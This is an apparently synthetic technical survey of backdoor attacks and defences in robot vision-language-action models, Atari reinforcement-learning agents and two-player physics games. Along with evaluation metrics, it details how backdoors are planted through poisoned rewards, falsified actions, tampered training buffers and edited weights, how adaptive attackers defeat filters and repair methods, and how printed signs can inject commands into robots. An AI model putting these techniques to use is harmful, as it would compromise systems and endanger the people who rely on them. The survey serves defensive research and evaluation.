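# Backdoor attacks and backdoor defences in robots and multi-agent systems: how far apart they are and how to test the difference

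## Backdoors in systems that act: terms, threat models and measures

A backdoor is behaviour that someone hides in a machine-learning model and that appears only in response to a cue, called the trigger. The trigger can be a coloured patch in a camera image, a mug on a table, a word in an instruction, a joint position of a robot arm or another player's moves. When the trigger is absent, the model performs about as well as one with no backdoor, so ordinary testing does not reveal the problem.

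Much of the early research on backdoors concerned classifiers, where the trigger changes a label. A robot or a game-playing agent instead runs a policy, a learned function that maps what the agent observes to what it does. An agent's mistake can change the situation it has to act in next, as when a robot arm drops a cup and has to keep working around it, whereas a classifier's error on one picture doesn't affect the next. This makes backdoors in such agents harder to detect, repair and score.

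### Backdoors, adversarial examples and prompt injection

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker alters at the moment of use in order to fool a model that nobody has tampered with. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttackVLA*, a benchmark of attacks on robot models, write it as

$$\hat{x} = x + \delta, \qquad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon,$$

where $x$ is the normal input, $\delta$ the alteration and $\varepsilon$ a limit on its size. A backdoor attacker works earlier, on the model itself. In the commonest version the attacker mixes $M$ altered training examples with $N$ clean ones, a poisoning rate of $\alpha = M/(N+M)$, and ordinary training on the mixture then teaches the model its normal task and the hidden one together.

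A model's resistance to adversarial patches is poor evidence that it resists backdoors, because an adversarial attacker has to find a weakness the model already has, while a backdoor attacker adds one. In the benchmark, an adversarial patch called TMA made the robot model OpenVLA fail every simulated task, but it caused failure in only 54.65% of trials on a second model, SpatialVLA, and 24.75% on a third, π0-fast. A backdoor triggered by a pixel patch caused failure in 100%, 99.5% and 98.75% of trials on the same three models, respectively.

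Prompt injection also does not change the model's weights. The attacker places text where a model will read it, and the model treats the text as a command. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a printed sign that a robot's camera reads correctly but that the robot wrongly treats as an instruction. The paper classifies an attack by the first boundary the attacker crosses, so a backdoor remains a supply-chain attack even if its trigger later arrives as a word or a picture.

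A trigger word and an injected sentence can look similar to someone reading the robot's inputs. The injected sentence states what the attacker wants and may work on any model that reads it, whereas the trigger word has no special effect on a clean copy of the model. One attack in Liu and colleagues' collection falls between the two. It poisons a few of the worked examples in a language model's prompt so that the model produces faulty plans under conditions the attacker chooses. Researchers call this a contextual backdoor, although it leaves the weights unchanged and repairing them could not remove it.

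### The control loop

At time $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$, the policy returns an action $a_t$, and the action changes the world and with it the next observation:

$$o_t \;\rightarrow\; a_t \sim \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t},\, l) \;\rightarrow\; o_{t+1}.$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $o_{\le t}$ for everything observed so far and $l$ for the instruction, if there is one. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, from start to success, failure or time-out. A policy query is one call to the policy. Many robot policies return a short sequence of actions from each query, called an action chunk.

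Suppose a robot arm has to put a cup on a shelf, and its policy has a backdoor that opens the gripper whenever a red mug is in view. During queries 0 to 3, the arm reaches for the cup, grips it and lifts it. Before query 4, someone sets a red mug on the table. The gripper opens, and the cup falls and rolls towards the edge. The mug is removed before query 5. The camera image no longer contains the trigger, but it shows an empty gripper and a cup lying on its side, a scene that perhaps no training demonstration contained. The gripper closes on air and the arm then knocks the cup to the floor, so a trigger that was in view for only one query has affected the rest of the rollout.

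A detector that looks for strange behaviour will find plenty of it at query 6, but by then the cup is gone. A tool that erases the mug from the image would have helped at query 4 but not at query 5, when the mug is no longer in the image. The final result alone does not show how much of the failure came from the backdoor and how much came from the trouble that a policy without a backdoor also has with fallen cups.

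Action chunks also make monitoring harder, because the robot moves between queries without a new look at the scene. *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey by Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), calls this interval a visual blind spot. A monitor that checks each query gets no new evidence until the chunk ends.

### Game agents, robot models and teams

A reinforcement-learning agent acts, receives a numerical reward $r_t$, and adjusts its policy to increase the expected sum $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$, where $\gamma \le 1$ discounts later rewards. The agent generates its training data by acting, so an attacker plants a backdoor by tampering with the observations, actions or rewards during training. The standard test environment is a set of emulated Atari console games, in which the agent receives screen images, chooses joystick moves and collects points. Rollouts take little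 compute, and a patch of altered pixels makes an easy trigger. However, the games involve no physical weight or friction, and the patch is not exposed to changes in lighting.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs robot actions. The survey by Li and colleagues describes the usual build: a visual encoder turns images into features, a large language model combines them with the instruction, and an action decoder produces the commands. For a typical arm each action has seven numbers: three for the change in position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. Most VLAs learn by behaviour cloning, which means copying demonstrations. Training minimises

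$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t},\, l)\right],$$

and this loss falls whenever the model reproduces what the demonstrator did, whether the demonstrator was honest or not. OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters that its developers trained on 970,000 robot episodes, is the main target in most published attack and defence studies.

Most of those studies run in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of robot-arm manipulation. Researchers commonly use four of its suites, each with ten tasks: LIBERO-Spatial, LIBERO-Object, LIBERO-Goal and LIBERO-10. The last has the longest tasks, and some papers call it LIBERO-Long.

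In a multi-agent system, each policy's observations include other agents. Where agents compete, an opponent's moves can serve as the trigger, so the attacker needs no access to the victim's sensors. Researchers study this in two-player games built on MuJoCo, a physics simulator, in which one jointed body tries, for instance, to run past another or push it out of a ring. Where agents cooperate, one backdoored member can lose the game for the whole team. The usual test is StarCraft micromanagement, in which each agent controls a single unit, observes only its near surroundings, and fights alongside its teammates against an enemy force. The score is the share of battles won. In a third arrangement, agents, often robots with language models as planners, send one another messages, which can carry a trigger or an injected command. Liu and colleagues treat messages between robots as a separate trust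 boundary, because the receiver has to establish who made a claim and whether that robot had the authority to make it.

### Who can plant a backdoor, and what the defender holds

A data supplier controls some of the demonstrations and nothing else. That share need not be large. The *AttackVLA* experiments use a poisoning rate of 4%, and *State Backdoor* (2026), in which the trigger is the robot's joint configuration, uses 10%.

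A training service controls far more. *BadVLA* (2025), an attack that makes robot models fail when a trigger appears, assumes that the attacker knows the architecture and the original weights. The attacker can add training samples, change the loss function and steer the optimisation, but cannot alter the architecture or interfere once the robot is in use. In *BadVLA*, "training as a service" refers to a setting where the service attacks its customer. The survey by Li and colleagues also applies the phrase to a customer who submits poisoned data to an honest service.

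A model distributor publishes a finished checkpoint, or a small add-on set of weights called an adapter, and the user doesn't learn how it was made. Someone with access to the stored weights can change the file after an honest training run. A simple integrity check detects this change if the owner recorded a fingerprint of the file beforehand. The check doesn't help against a dishonest distributor, because the fingerprint will match the backdoored file.

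Defenders also differ in what they have access to. The user of a model behind a remote interface may see only its outputs. Someone who runs an open model can read its weights and its hidden states, the internal activations that each input produces. *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a defence that works while the robot runs, assumes a defender with this second kind of access, who can also edit each image before it reaches the policy and collect a few clean episodes, but who has no poisoned data and does not retrain the model. A clean reference model, known to be free of the backdoor, would help a defender most, but a defender who had one would often do better to deploy it instead of the suspect model.

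The most common assumption is that the defender has clean rollouts. *TMT* (2026), another run-time detector for VLAs, defines these as rollouts without a trigger, whether or not the robot completed its task. The defender collects them by running the suspect model, and must therefore be sure that no trigger was present without knowing what the trigger is. That is probably safe to assume if the trigger is a white patch, but it may not be if the trigger is a household object.

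A method's requirements can also differ from what its summary suggests. *TMT* trains its two networks on clean rollouts alone, but it chooses which of the model's internal layers to watch only after it has flagged and confirmed a suspicious rollout on a familiar task. This part of the detector therefore can't be finalised until a backdoor has actually been activated.

Threat models also make assumptions about what the attacker knows. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the backdoor to evade it. Fu and colleagues explicitly exclude from their robustness claim any attacker who imitates the normal internal signals that their method monitors. This leaves open how well the defence would work against an attacker who had read the paper.

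### Defences by the time at which they act

| Defence | When it acts | What it needs | Where it stops helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data screening | Before training | The training data | An outside trainer or distributor may never show the data |
| Model inspection | Before use | Weights, or many trial queries | The search may not cover the right kind of trigger |
| Purification | Before use | Weights and suitable training examples | The repair can cost normal skill or leave the backdoor in place |
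| Run-time detection | During a rollout | Outputs or hidden states, plus clean rollouts to set a threshold | An alarm does not finish the task |
| Run-time recovery | During a rollout | A way to remove the trigger's influence or a safe policy to fall back on | It cannot undo what the robot has already done |

Model inspection includes trigger inversion, a search for an input pattern that would activate a hidden behaviour. For a classifier, the search has a clear target, a small patch that pushes every image towards one label. For a policy, it has no such clear target. As *TMT* points out, a triggered policy need not produce a fixed output across states and moments, and each action can look plausible by itself.

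Purification changes a model's weights to remove a backdoor while keeping the model's normal skill. The purification method in *TMT* runs the same actions in two copies of a scene, one with the trigger and one without, and trains the model to act in both as it acted in the clean copy. The method needs no clean reference model, but someone must have found the trigger first, so this kind of repair almost requires a working detector.

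Run-time detection and recovery are attractive because they require no access to the training data or the training process, but they must be fast enough to keep up with the robot. The *TMT* experiments on a physical arm leave out two older detectors, STRIP and TeCo, because both query the policy repeatedly for each image and took longer than the time available.

### What the measures count

Two quantities appear in nearly every paper. The clean success rate is the share of trigger-free rollouts in which the agent completes its task, and the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered rollouts in which the attacker gets what was intended:

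$$\text{Clean success} = \frac{\text{trigger-free rollouts completed}}{\text{all trigger-free rollouts}}, \qquad \text{ASR} = \frac{\text{triggered rollouts with the intended result}}{\text{all triggered rollouts}}.$$

The ASR depends on what the attacker intends. If the attacker only wants disruption, any failure counts, so the ASR is 1 minus the task success rate under the trigger. If the attacker wants the arm to put a particular object in a particular place, only that result counts, out of many possible ones. Suppose that 80 of 100 triggered rollouts fail and that 30 of those end as the attacker planned. The ASR is then 80% for disruption and 30% for the specific placement.

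The *AttackVLA* benchmark uses both of these counts and a third, the share of trials in which the arm stays still (the static-state rate). On one physical arm, it reports a 42.5% failure rate for an adversarial patch, a 20% static-state rate for a backdoor that opens the gripper, and a 50% goal rate for a backdoor with a chosen action sequence. These rates measure different outcomes, so they can't be used to rank the attacks. A paper's count also does not always match its attack. The survey by Li and colleagues describes *State Backdoor* as a search for triggers that induce a target action, but *State Backdoor* counts any triggered episode in which the attack makes the task fail.

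The choice of ASR definition can determine whether a defence appears to work. If a monitor halts the robot whenever it detects the trigger, the attacker's goal is never reached and goal-based ASR falls to zero, but failure-based ASR rises to 100% because the task is never completed either.

Failure counts have another weakness, which Li and colleagues acknowledge: robots fail without any help. In their experiments one backdoored version of SpatialVLA completed only 14.3% of its LIBERO-10 rollouts with no trigger present. A bare failure count would have credited the attacker with 85.7% before anyone showed the robot a trigger. *BadVLA* corrects for this by comparing the attacked model with an unpoisoned baseline:

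$$\text{ASR} = \min\left(1,\; \left(1 - \frac{S_{\text{trig}}}{\hat{S}_{\text{trig}}}\right)\cdot\frac{S_{\text{clean}}}{\hat{S}_{\text{clean}}}\right),$$

where $S$ is the attacked model's success rate, with or without the trigger, and $\hat{S}$ the baseline's. In one test the baseline completed 96.7% of rollouts in both conditions, while the attacked model completed 95.0% without the trigger and none with it, which gives 98.2%. A model that training has ruined altogether scores 0% here and 100% on the bare count. *TrustVLA* uses a simpler relative form, the fraction of trigger-free success that the trigger destroys.

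For robots that use a language model as a planner, Liu and colleagues report two measures: the share of trials in which the plan meets the attacker's goal, and the share in which the final state of the world does. The first measure alone can overstate the danger, because the planner may produce a plan for a harmful goal that the robot lacks the skills to carry out.

Detectors have their own pair of rates, both at the level of whole rollouts:

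$$\text{Detection rate} = \frac{\text{triggered rollouts with an alarm}}{\text{all triggered rollouts}}, \qquad \text{False alarm rate} = \frac{\text{trigger-free rollouts with an alarm}}{\text{all trigger-free rollouts}}.$$

One alarm is enough to flag a rollout, so a small false-alarm rate per query can produce a large false-alarm rate per rollout. If each query independently had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a rollout of 100 queries would have a $1 - 0.999^{100}$, or about 9.5%, chance of being falsely flagged. In practice, successive camera images resemble each other, so false alarms will tend to cluster and the rate per rollout will usually be lower.

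Detection delay is the number of queries between the trigger's onset and the first alarm at or after it:

$$\text{Delay} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i \in D}\left(q_i^{\text{alarm}} - q_i^{\text{onset}}\right),$$

where $D$ contains only the triggered rollouts that had such an alarm. Missed rollouts drop out of the average, which can flatter a poor detector. In the *TMT* comparison an older anomaly detector, Deep SVDD, had a mean delay of zero against GoBA, a backdoor that redirects the robot to an attacker's goal. It flagged 42.86% of triggered rollouts and 42.86% of trigger-free ones, so its prompt alarms carried no information. The detection rate can also credit alarms that sound before the trigger appears. Against DropVLA, a backdoor that opens the gripper, *TrustVLA* has a detection rate of 0.4% in the same comparison with no alarm at or after onset. A delay in queries has to become seconds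 before it means much physically: with eight actions per chunk and ten actions a second, five queries last four seconds.

Some papers also report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen triggered rollout receives a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen trigger-free one. AUC summarises how well the scores separate the two groups across all thresholds, but a deployed detector uses only one. In the *TMT* comparison, STRIP reached an AUC of 0.94 against GoBA but caught 4% of triggered rollouts at the threshold it used.

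Recovery asks for more than an alarm:

$$\text{Recovery rate} = \frac{\text{triggered rollouts in which the defended agent completes the original task}}{\text{all triggered rollouts}}.$$

The natural baseline is the clean success rate of the same defended agent, since a defence shouldn't have to make a robot better at its job than it already was. Fu and colleagues report detection and recovery separately because a repair can fail even after a correct alarm. If only task success is measured, a robot that stops safely counts as a failure, even if it was holding a knife near someone's hand. Safe stops should therefore be counted separately from both recoveries and crashes.

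## Atari agents with an image patch as the trigger

Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019), in *TrojDRL*, used six Atari games to plant what they believed were the first backdoors in deep reinforcement-learning agents, whose policy is a neural network. Much of the later work on defences keeps their set-up, in which the trigger is a small patch on the game screen and the attacker wants the agent to make one particular joystick move.

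### A patch and a changed reward

The trigger is a 3×3-pixel patch in the upper left corner of the screen. During training, the attacker adds it to a small number of screens and changes the agent's rewards on those screens. In the targeted variant, one chosen action earns +1 and every other action −1, so the agent learns to take that action whenever the patch is visible. In the untargeted variant, the attacker substitutes random actions and rewards them all, so the agent learns to act at random when the patch is visible. Rewards on all other screens stay the same, so the agent still learns to play well.

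Kiourti and colleagues considered two attackers. One is a dishonest training service that can change the screens, the actions and the rewards. The other is weaker, supplying only the game environment, and can't change the agent's actions. Both attackers succeeded. The targeted variant required altering as few as 20,000 of 80 million training screens (0.025%), and the agents then chose the target action 99–100% of the time when the patch was visible. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out tiles, backdoored agents lost a life after an average of 20 to 26 screens with the patch, compared with 723 for an ordinary agent. Without the patch, the backdoored agents lasted at least as long as the ordinary one.

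Later measurements of the same attack disagree. Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, found that their TrojDRL agent took the target action in only 26.9% of triggered steps in Breakout, about what choosing at random among the game's four actions would give. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2025), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, measured 99.3% in the same game. A defence reported to work against TrojDRL may therefore have removed a strong backdoor or a weak one. These papers also compute ASR over single actions, not whole rollouts, so a high value means that the agent usually takes the target action when the trigger is present. The damage to its score must be measured separately.

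Kiourti and colleagues tried existing defences designed for image classifiers. Activation clustering sorts the training images by the network's internal response and looks for a separate group of poisoned ones. It failed even when 10% of the images carried the patch, because an agent can have several good reasons for the same move, so its clean images already form more than one group. Neural Cleanse, a trigger-inversion method that runs one search for each possible output, found something close to the real patch in the targeted Breakout agent. It failed on the untargeted agent, whose trigger leads to no single output.

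### Filtering the screen

*Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) filters every observation before the policy receives it, without searching for the trigger. The defender needs some clean episodes and must be able to run the policy, but does not need to access its weights or retrain it.

The filter comes from the statistics of clean play. The defender collects clean observations, computes their covariance and orders its eigenvectors $u_1, \dots, u_D$ by how much the observations vary along each. The first $d$ of them span a safe subspace $E$, and the policy sees only the part of each observation that lies in it:

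$$\hat{s} = \mathrm{Proj}_E(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} u_i u_i^{\top} s.$$

The guarantee depends on the assumption that the trigger $f$ lies entirely outside $E$, in directions along which clean observations hardly vary. In that case

$$\mathrm{Proj}_E(s + f) = \mathrm{Proj}_E(s),$$

and the policy receives the same input with the trigger as without it. The filter must also leave normal play intact. For this, clean observations may extend only a limited distance outside $E$, a condition that *Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (2024) restates, and the policy's output must not change sharply when its input changes a little. If all of this holds, the guarantee covers any trigger outside the subspace, however the attacker planted the backdoor.

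Bharti and colleagues tested the filter on Breakout and a version of Boxing. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) tested it again on Breakout in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*. With 32,768 clean samples and a safe subspace of 20,000 dimensions, the filter neutralised a white corner patch and the agent kept its normal score. They then replaced the patch with a missing tile. Tiles often disappear in Breakout, but the game's rules could not produce this particular gap. The filter left the gap in the picture, and the agent's score did not recover. Results improved slightly when the subspace exceeded 25,000 dimensions, but adding more brought no clear gain. The computation took several days, longer than training the agent.

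This failure does not contradict the theorem, which never covered such triggers. But the assumption limits what the attacker may choose, and the defender cannot enforce it. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) still adopts it for agents that control mobile networks. Under a threat model that confines the trigger to the discarded directions, it reports full recovery with as few as eight clean samples.

### Reading the network's activations

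Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis proposed examining the policy network's activations instead. A trigger such as a gap in a row of tiles may look ordinary on the screen, but the network has learned to treat it differently, so its activations should differ too. The method requires the weights and the original environment, but no retraining or examples of the trigger.

The detector records how strongly neurons in the policy network respond during 10,000 trigger-free episodes and sets a normal range for each neuron, for example from the 2nd to the 98th percentile. In use, it counts the neurons outside their range and raises an alarm if the count passes a threshold. The best version caught 92% of triggered episodes and falsely flagged 3% of clean ones.

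These figures come from MiniGrid, a world of coloured squares in which the agent must reach a goal without stepping into lava. The trigger was a cross-shaped arrangement of lava squares, so the detector was not tested on the missing tile that got past the filter in Breakout. The 92% is the best result among nine choices of range and 80 thresholds, and a defender without triggered episodes could not have known which to pick. Most of the nine versions had an AUC above 0.95, however, which makes this less of a problem. Nobody in this experiment tried to train a backdoor with normal-looking activations, which is a more serious gap. Vyas and colleagues suggest handing control to a person after an alarm.

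### Repairing the policy

*BIRD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) and *SHINE* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) change the policy itself. *BIRD* starts from a finished policy and a clean environment, with no knowledge of the attack or the training process. It treats recovering the trigger as an optimisation problem and then removes the backdoor. *SHINE* also identifies the trigger and retrains the policy, so both methods depend on finding the trigger first.

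The original evaluations of SHINE and BIRD both included Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. When Vyas and colleagues repeated the tests in 2025, both defences worked well against TrojDRL. In Pong, where the maximum score is 21, the repaired agents averaged 20.9 with SHINE and 20.0 with BIRD. In Space Invaders they averaged 545 and 548, compared with roughly 600 for an ordinary agent.

### Attackers with a guarantee

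TrojDRL does not guarantee that the agent will learn the backdoor, because the attacker's fixed bonus and penalty may not outweigh the rewards the agent expects later. *SleeperNets* (2024) replaced the fixed amounts with a reward that cancels the expected value of everything that follows. In a triggered state, the target action is then worth 1 and every other action 0, so the attacker can prove that the backdoor will succeed.

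The proof requires that the attacker can set any reward at all. Rathbun and colleagues show why this is a weakness with a small example. An agent can take a good action, which earns 1 point at every later step, or a bad one, which ends the game. With a discount of $\gamma = 0.99$ the good action is worth

$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} = 99.$$

If rewards must stay between 0 and 1, the attacker can raise the value of the bad action only to 1, but needs a reward of around 100 to make it look better. In Q\*bert, where normal rewards lie between 0 and 1, SleeperNets and TrojDRL produced values as high as +6 and as low as −5. A training programme that clips rewards to the normal range, as many do, removes most of the effect, and a simple check for impossible rewards would detect the attack. Both measures take little effort, but only someone who controls the training can use them. The check also has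 to use the game's true range. Kiourti and colleagues normalised rewards to between −1 and 1, and their original values of ±1 would pass a check against that wider interval.

Adversarial inception avoids the limit by falsifying the record of the agent's actions. When the agent makes a good move that leads to a good outcome, the attacker adds the trigger to the stored screen image and replaces the recorded action with the one the attacker wants. The agent then learns that the attacker's action led to the good outcome. In the example above, the bad action is now worth 1 + 99 = 100 in the triggered state and the good one is still worth 99, with no reward outside the normal range.

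Rathbun and colleagues prove that, under this construction, the target action is optimal in every triggered state, and that a policy is optimal in normal states of the altered task exactly when it is optimal in the original. The proofs assume that the attacker always knows the best action. The practical attack, Q-Incept, has to estimate it, so its success has to be tested by experiment. The table gives the share of triggered states in which the agent took the target action, with all rewards kept within the normal range.

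| Environment | Limit on poisoned steps | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Q\*bert | 0.3% | 100% | 55.6% | 22.5% |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 100% | 11.3% | 13.5% |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 100% | 0% | 4.4% |
| Safety Car (simulated robot car) | 0.1% | 100% | 87.0% | 54.0% |
| CAGE-2 (defence of a computer network) | 1% | 93.2% | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Highway Merge (simplified driving) | 10% | 61.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

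Highway Merge was the hardest to attack. Its rewards are never negative, so the attacker cannot punish the agent for ignoring the trigger. Each episode also ends at the first crash. Rathbun and colleagues suggest that a task's design might offer some protection.

They also attacked the filter of Bharti and colleagues, using Q\*bert. Against an ordinary patch, the filter reduced the ASR to 18% while the agent kept a high score, but it left a visible smudge of the patch in the corner. An adaptive attacker can run the same filter and train the agent to respond to the smudge. The attacker then shows the ordinary patch, and the filter turns it into the smudge that triggers the backdoor. Against this attack, no filter setting gave both a low ASR and a good score. The paper's conclusion lists BIRD among the defences with demonstrated shortcomings, but the main experiments do not include it. Another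 attack from the same year, *TooBadRL* (2025), optimises the trigger itself.

### Tampered code and tampered weights

Vyas and colleagues argued in 2025 that an attacker needs less access than the researchers above all assumed. One of their two attacks, TrojanentRL, alters the rollout buffer, the software that stores an agent's experience during training. Developers usually download this component and rarely read its code. The altered buffer detects a white patch and changes the rewards, so every agent trained with it acquires the backdoor.

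They argue, but do not measure, that TrojanentRL survives full retraining and is therefore robust to BIRD and SHINE. The argument applies to a defender who retrains with the same infected buffer, but not to one who uses a clean copy. Defenders should therefore check the software before relying on any repair that uses it. As an attack, TrojanentRL closely resembles TrojDRL, including in its low rate of target actions in Breakout (29.9%).

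InfrectroRL modifies a trained model and needs no training data. The attacker edits the weights so that one neuron in each layer forms a path that stays inactive in normal play and forces the target action when the trigger appears. Across six games, the agents took the target action in at least 99% of triggered steps. They kept their full normal score in three games but only 85% of it in Q\*bert and 87% in Seaquest, losses that a careful buyer might notice.

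The paper also gives a bound on this loss:

$$|\Delta J| \;\le\; \frac{2\,r_{max}}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{\gamma\,\delta}{1-\gamma} + \frac{B}{\sigma}\right).$$

Here $\Delta J$ is the difference in expected total reward between the original policy and a copy without the neurons that the attacker took over. In clean play, this copy earns the same as the backdoored policy. $r_{max}$ is the largest reward for a single step, $B$ measures how much those neurons mattered, $\sigma$ is the randomness of the policy, and $\delta$ limits how far the two policies' next states can differ. The bound is probably too loose to reassure an attacker. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and non-negative rewards, an agent can earn at most $100\,r_{max}$, and the part of the bound that contains $\delta$ exceeds this on its own once $\delta$ is above about 0.005. Also, the proof is for fully connected networks, whereas agents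 that play from the screen normally use convolutional ones.

BIRD and SHINE both did badly against InfrectroRL. The table shows the average score after each defence.

| Defence | Attack | Pong | Breakout | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHINE | TrojDRL | 20.9 | 330.0 | 545.0 |
| SHINE | InfrectroRL | −20.4 | 5.0 | 190.0 |
| BIRD | TrojDRL | 20.0 | 275.0 | 548.0 |
| BIRD | InfrectroRL | −19.9 | 16.9 | 263.5 |

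In Pong, −21 is the worst possible score, so the defences recovered almost nothing. Vyas and colleagues say that InfrectroRL entirely bypassed both defences in all three games, but this slightly overstates the result for BIRD in Space Invaders. By the paper's figures, an undefended agent in that game would score about 160 when triggered. BIRD raised the average to 263.5, and its best episode reached 620.

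Vyas and colleagues attribute the failure to the defences' focus on the input image, but they do not isolate the cause. The inactive path may offer a more specific explanation, because its first neuron outputs zero unless the pixels almost match the trigger. A search that follows the network's gradients would therefore get no gradient from the path to guide it towards the trigger, and further training on clean play would leave the path almost unchanged.

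The same paper recommends activation analysis as the more promising direction for defences but does not test the 2024 detector. That detector counts abnormal neurons, and InfrectroRL uses only one per layer, so the count might stay below the threshold. A detector that measured how extreme each neuron's response was could find the backdoor more easily. More recent defences act while the agent is playing. They include *PolicyGuard* (2026), *BehaviorGuard* (2026) and *Plan2Cleanse* (2026), which uses Monte Carlo planning.

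### From a game screen to a robot

A defence's failure on Atari is stronger evidence of how it will perform on robots than its success is. If a filter cannot remove a trigger as simple as a missing tile on a noise-free screen, there is little reason to expect it to remove one such as a mug in a kitchen. A defence that succeeds on Atari may depend on features of the games that a robot's surroundings lack.

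The fixed view is one such feature. An Atari screen shows the same background in the same pixels throughout, which makes a foreign patch easy to separate from normal play. A camera on a robot's wrist moves with the arm, and the light changes during the day, so clean images vary in far more directions, leaving fewer that a filter could discard without harming normal performance. An everyday object used as a trigger also resembles the missing tile more than it does the white square.

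The small set of actions helps the defender too. In Breakout, Neural Cleanse ran one search for each of the four moves. A robot arm's action consists of seven numbers, so there is no such short list to search. Kiourti and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that all the defences they knew of relied on discrete outputs. They did not demonstrate their own attack on continuous control either. The formal setting of adversarial inception also assumes discrete actions.

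Exact placement of the trigger makes the results harder to interpret for both the attack and the defence. In these experiments, the attacker writes the same values into the same pixels each time, which assumes that the attacker controls the image stream. A physical object changes in size, angle and brightness as the robot moves. InfrectroRL might well fail under these changes, since its first neuron requires a near-exact match. But a defender searching for the trigger would have to consider every view of an object instead of one patch in one position.

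How easily an agent can be poisoned also depends on the game. The evaluations of the filter, BIRD and SHINE all include Breakout, which Rathbun and colleagues found to be by far the easiest environment to poison. They think this is because the player can often stand still for several steps without harm. All three attacks in their comparison reached at least 99% in Breakout, but ranged from 0% to 100% in Frogger, where one wrong step can be fatal. A robot carrying a full cup is probably closer to the Frogger case, since one wrong movement can spill it.

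Finally, the BIRD and SHINE results are average scores over whole games. The repaired agents averaged 330 points in Breakout after SHINE and 275 after BIRD, but these averages do not measure how often the trigger still caused a harmful move. An agent can make up the points after losing a life in a game, but a robot cannot undo the damage after dropping a glass.

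## Two-player games in which an opponent's moves are the trigger

*BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021) describes a backdoor that the attacker activates by playing against the victim and making a certain sequence of moves. The victim then plays to lose. To activate a backdoor in an Atari agent, the attacker has to put pixels into the image that the agent receives, which is hard to do to a machine with its own sensors. The paper gives the example of a driver, who can change what a self-driving car's camera records by pulling in front of it but can't make a landmark disappear. The attack in *BACKDOORL* needs only the kind of influence that the driver has.

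### How the victim learns to lose

The attacker in BackdooRL is a dishonest developer who trains a policy for a customer or publishes one for download. The customer can read the program but can't recognise a backdoor in the weights. They could therefore spot the simplest design, a program that contains a winning policy and a losing policy and switches between them when the trigger appears. Wang and colleagues used such a program only as a teacher for the network that the customer receives.

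They trained the losing policy first, by reversing the game's reward $R_t$ and adding a constant penalty $c < 0$ for every step:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \,(c - R_t)\right].$$

The penalty makes the policy lose quickly. Speed matters because the trigger may last only a few steps, and the victim's memory of it then fades over some hundreds of steps. The victim is an LSTM, a neural network that carries a memory from one step to the next. A policy that does nothing loses more slowly, since its motionless body can block the opponent's path. The trained policy needed 12% to 51% fewer steps to lose.

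Wang and colleagues then had the two-policy program play against an opponent who sometimes performed the trigger, and trained a single LSTM on the recorded games to copy the program. The recordings did not include the flag that made the program switch policies, so the LSTM had to learn to recognise the trigger from the opponent's movements.

They tested the attack in four MuJoCo games. In Run to Goal, two players face each other and each tries to reach its own finish line first. One version uses four-legged "ants" with 8 joints and another uses humanoids with 17. In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner has to get past a blocker. In Sumo, a humanoid wins by touching its opponent and staying upright until the opponent falls. The opponent triggered the backdoor by standing still at the start of the game or, in Sumo, about 60 steps into it. The table gives the share of games each agent won.

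| Game | Ordinary agent | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, with trigger | With trigger, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (ants) | 51.0% | 49.9% | 23.8% | 39.0% |
| Run to Goal (humanoids) | 47.4% | 47.1% | 9.9% | 5.0% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 49.5% | 49.9% | 17.0% | 23.8% |
| Sumo (humanoids) | 35.5% | 28.1% | 10.9% | 22.5% |

The trigger lowered the victim's winning rate by 17 to 37 percentage points. Wang and colleagues also write that it raised the losing rate by 4 to 33 points, but by their own figures the losing rate in Run to Goal with humanoids fell from 52.2% to 20.8%, because 69.3% of the triggered games ended in a tie. That result would satisfy an attacker who wanted to stop the victim from winning, but not one who wanted to win. Even without the trigger, the backdoored Sumo agent won less often than an ordinary agent, which a careful customer might notice.

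Longer triggers did more damage. The ant won 40.9% of games after a 5-step trigger and 5.0% after a 100-step one. However, a person can spot a long pause more easily.

The last column shows the results of the defence Wang and colleagues tried, which was to train each victim further on 1,000 normal games. This helped in three of the four games and did harm in the other. Another 500 rounds of training changed the winning rates by only about 1 point. Their explanation is that the trigger almost never occurs in normal play, so the extra training does little to remove the network's response to it. A better repair would need games that contain the trigger, but the defender doesn't know what the trigger is.

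### Why methods made for images do not carry over

To invert a trigger in these games, the defender would have to search for a sequence of moves without knowing its length, whereas trigger inversion on screen images searches for a small patch in a single picture. Each humanoid move consists of 17 continuous numbers, so a 25-step trigger is a point in a 425-dimensional space. The defender also cannot write the sequence straight into the victim's observations, and would have to control an opponent whose body produces it under the game's physics.

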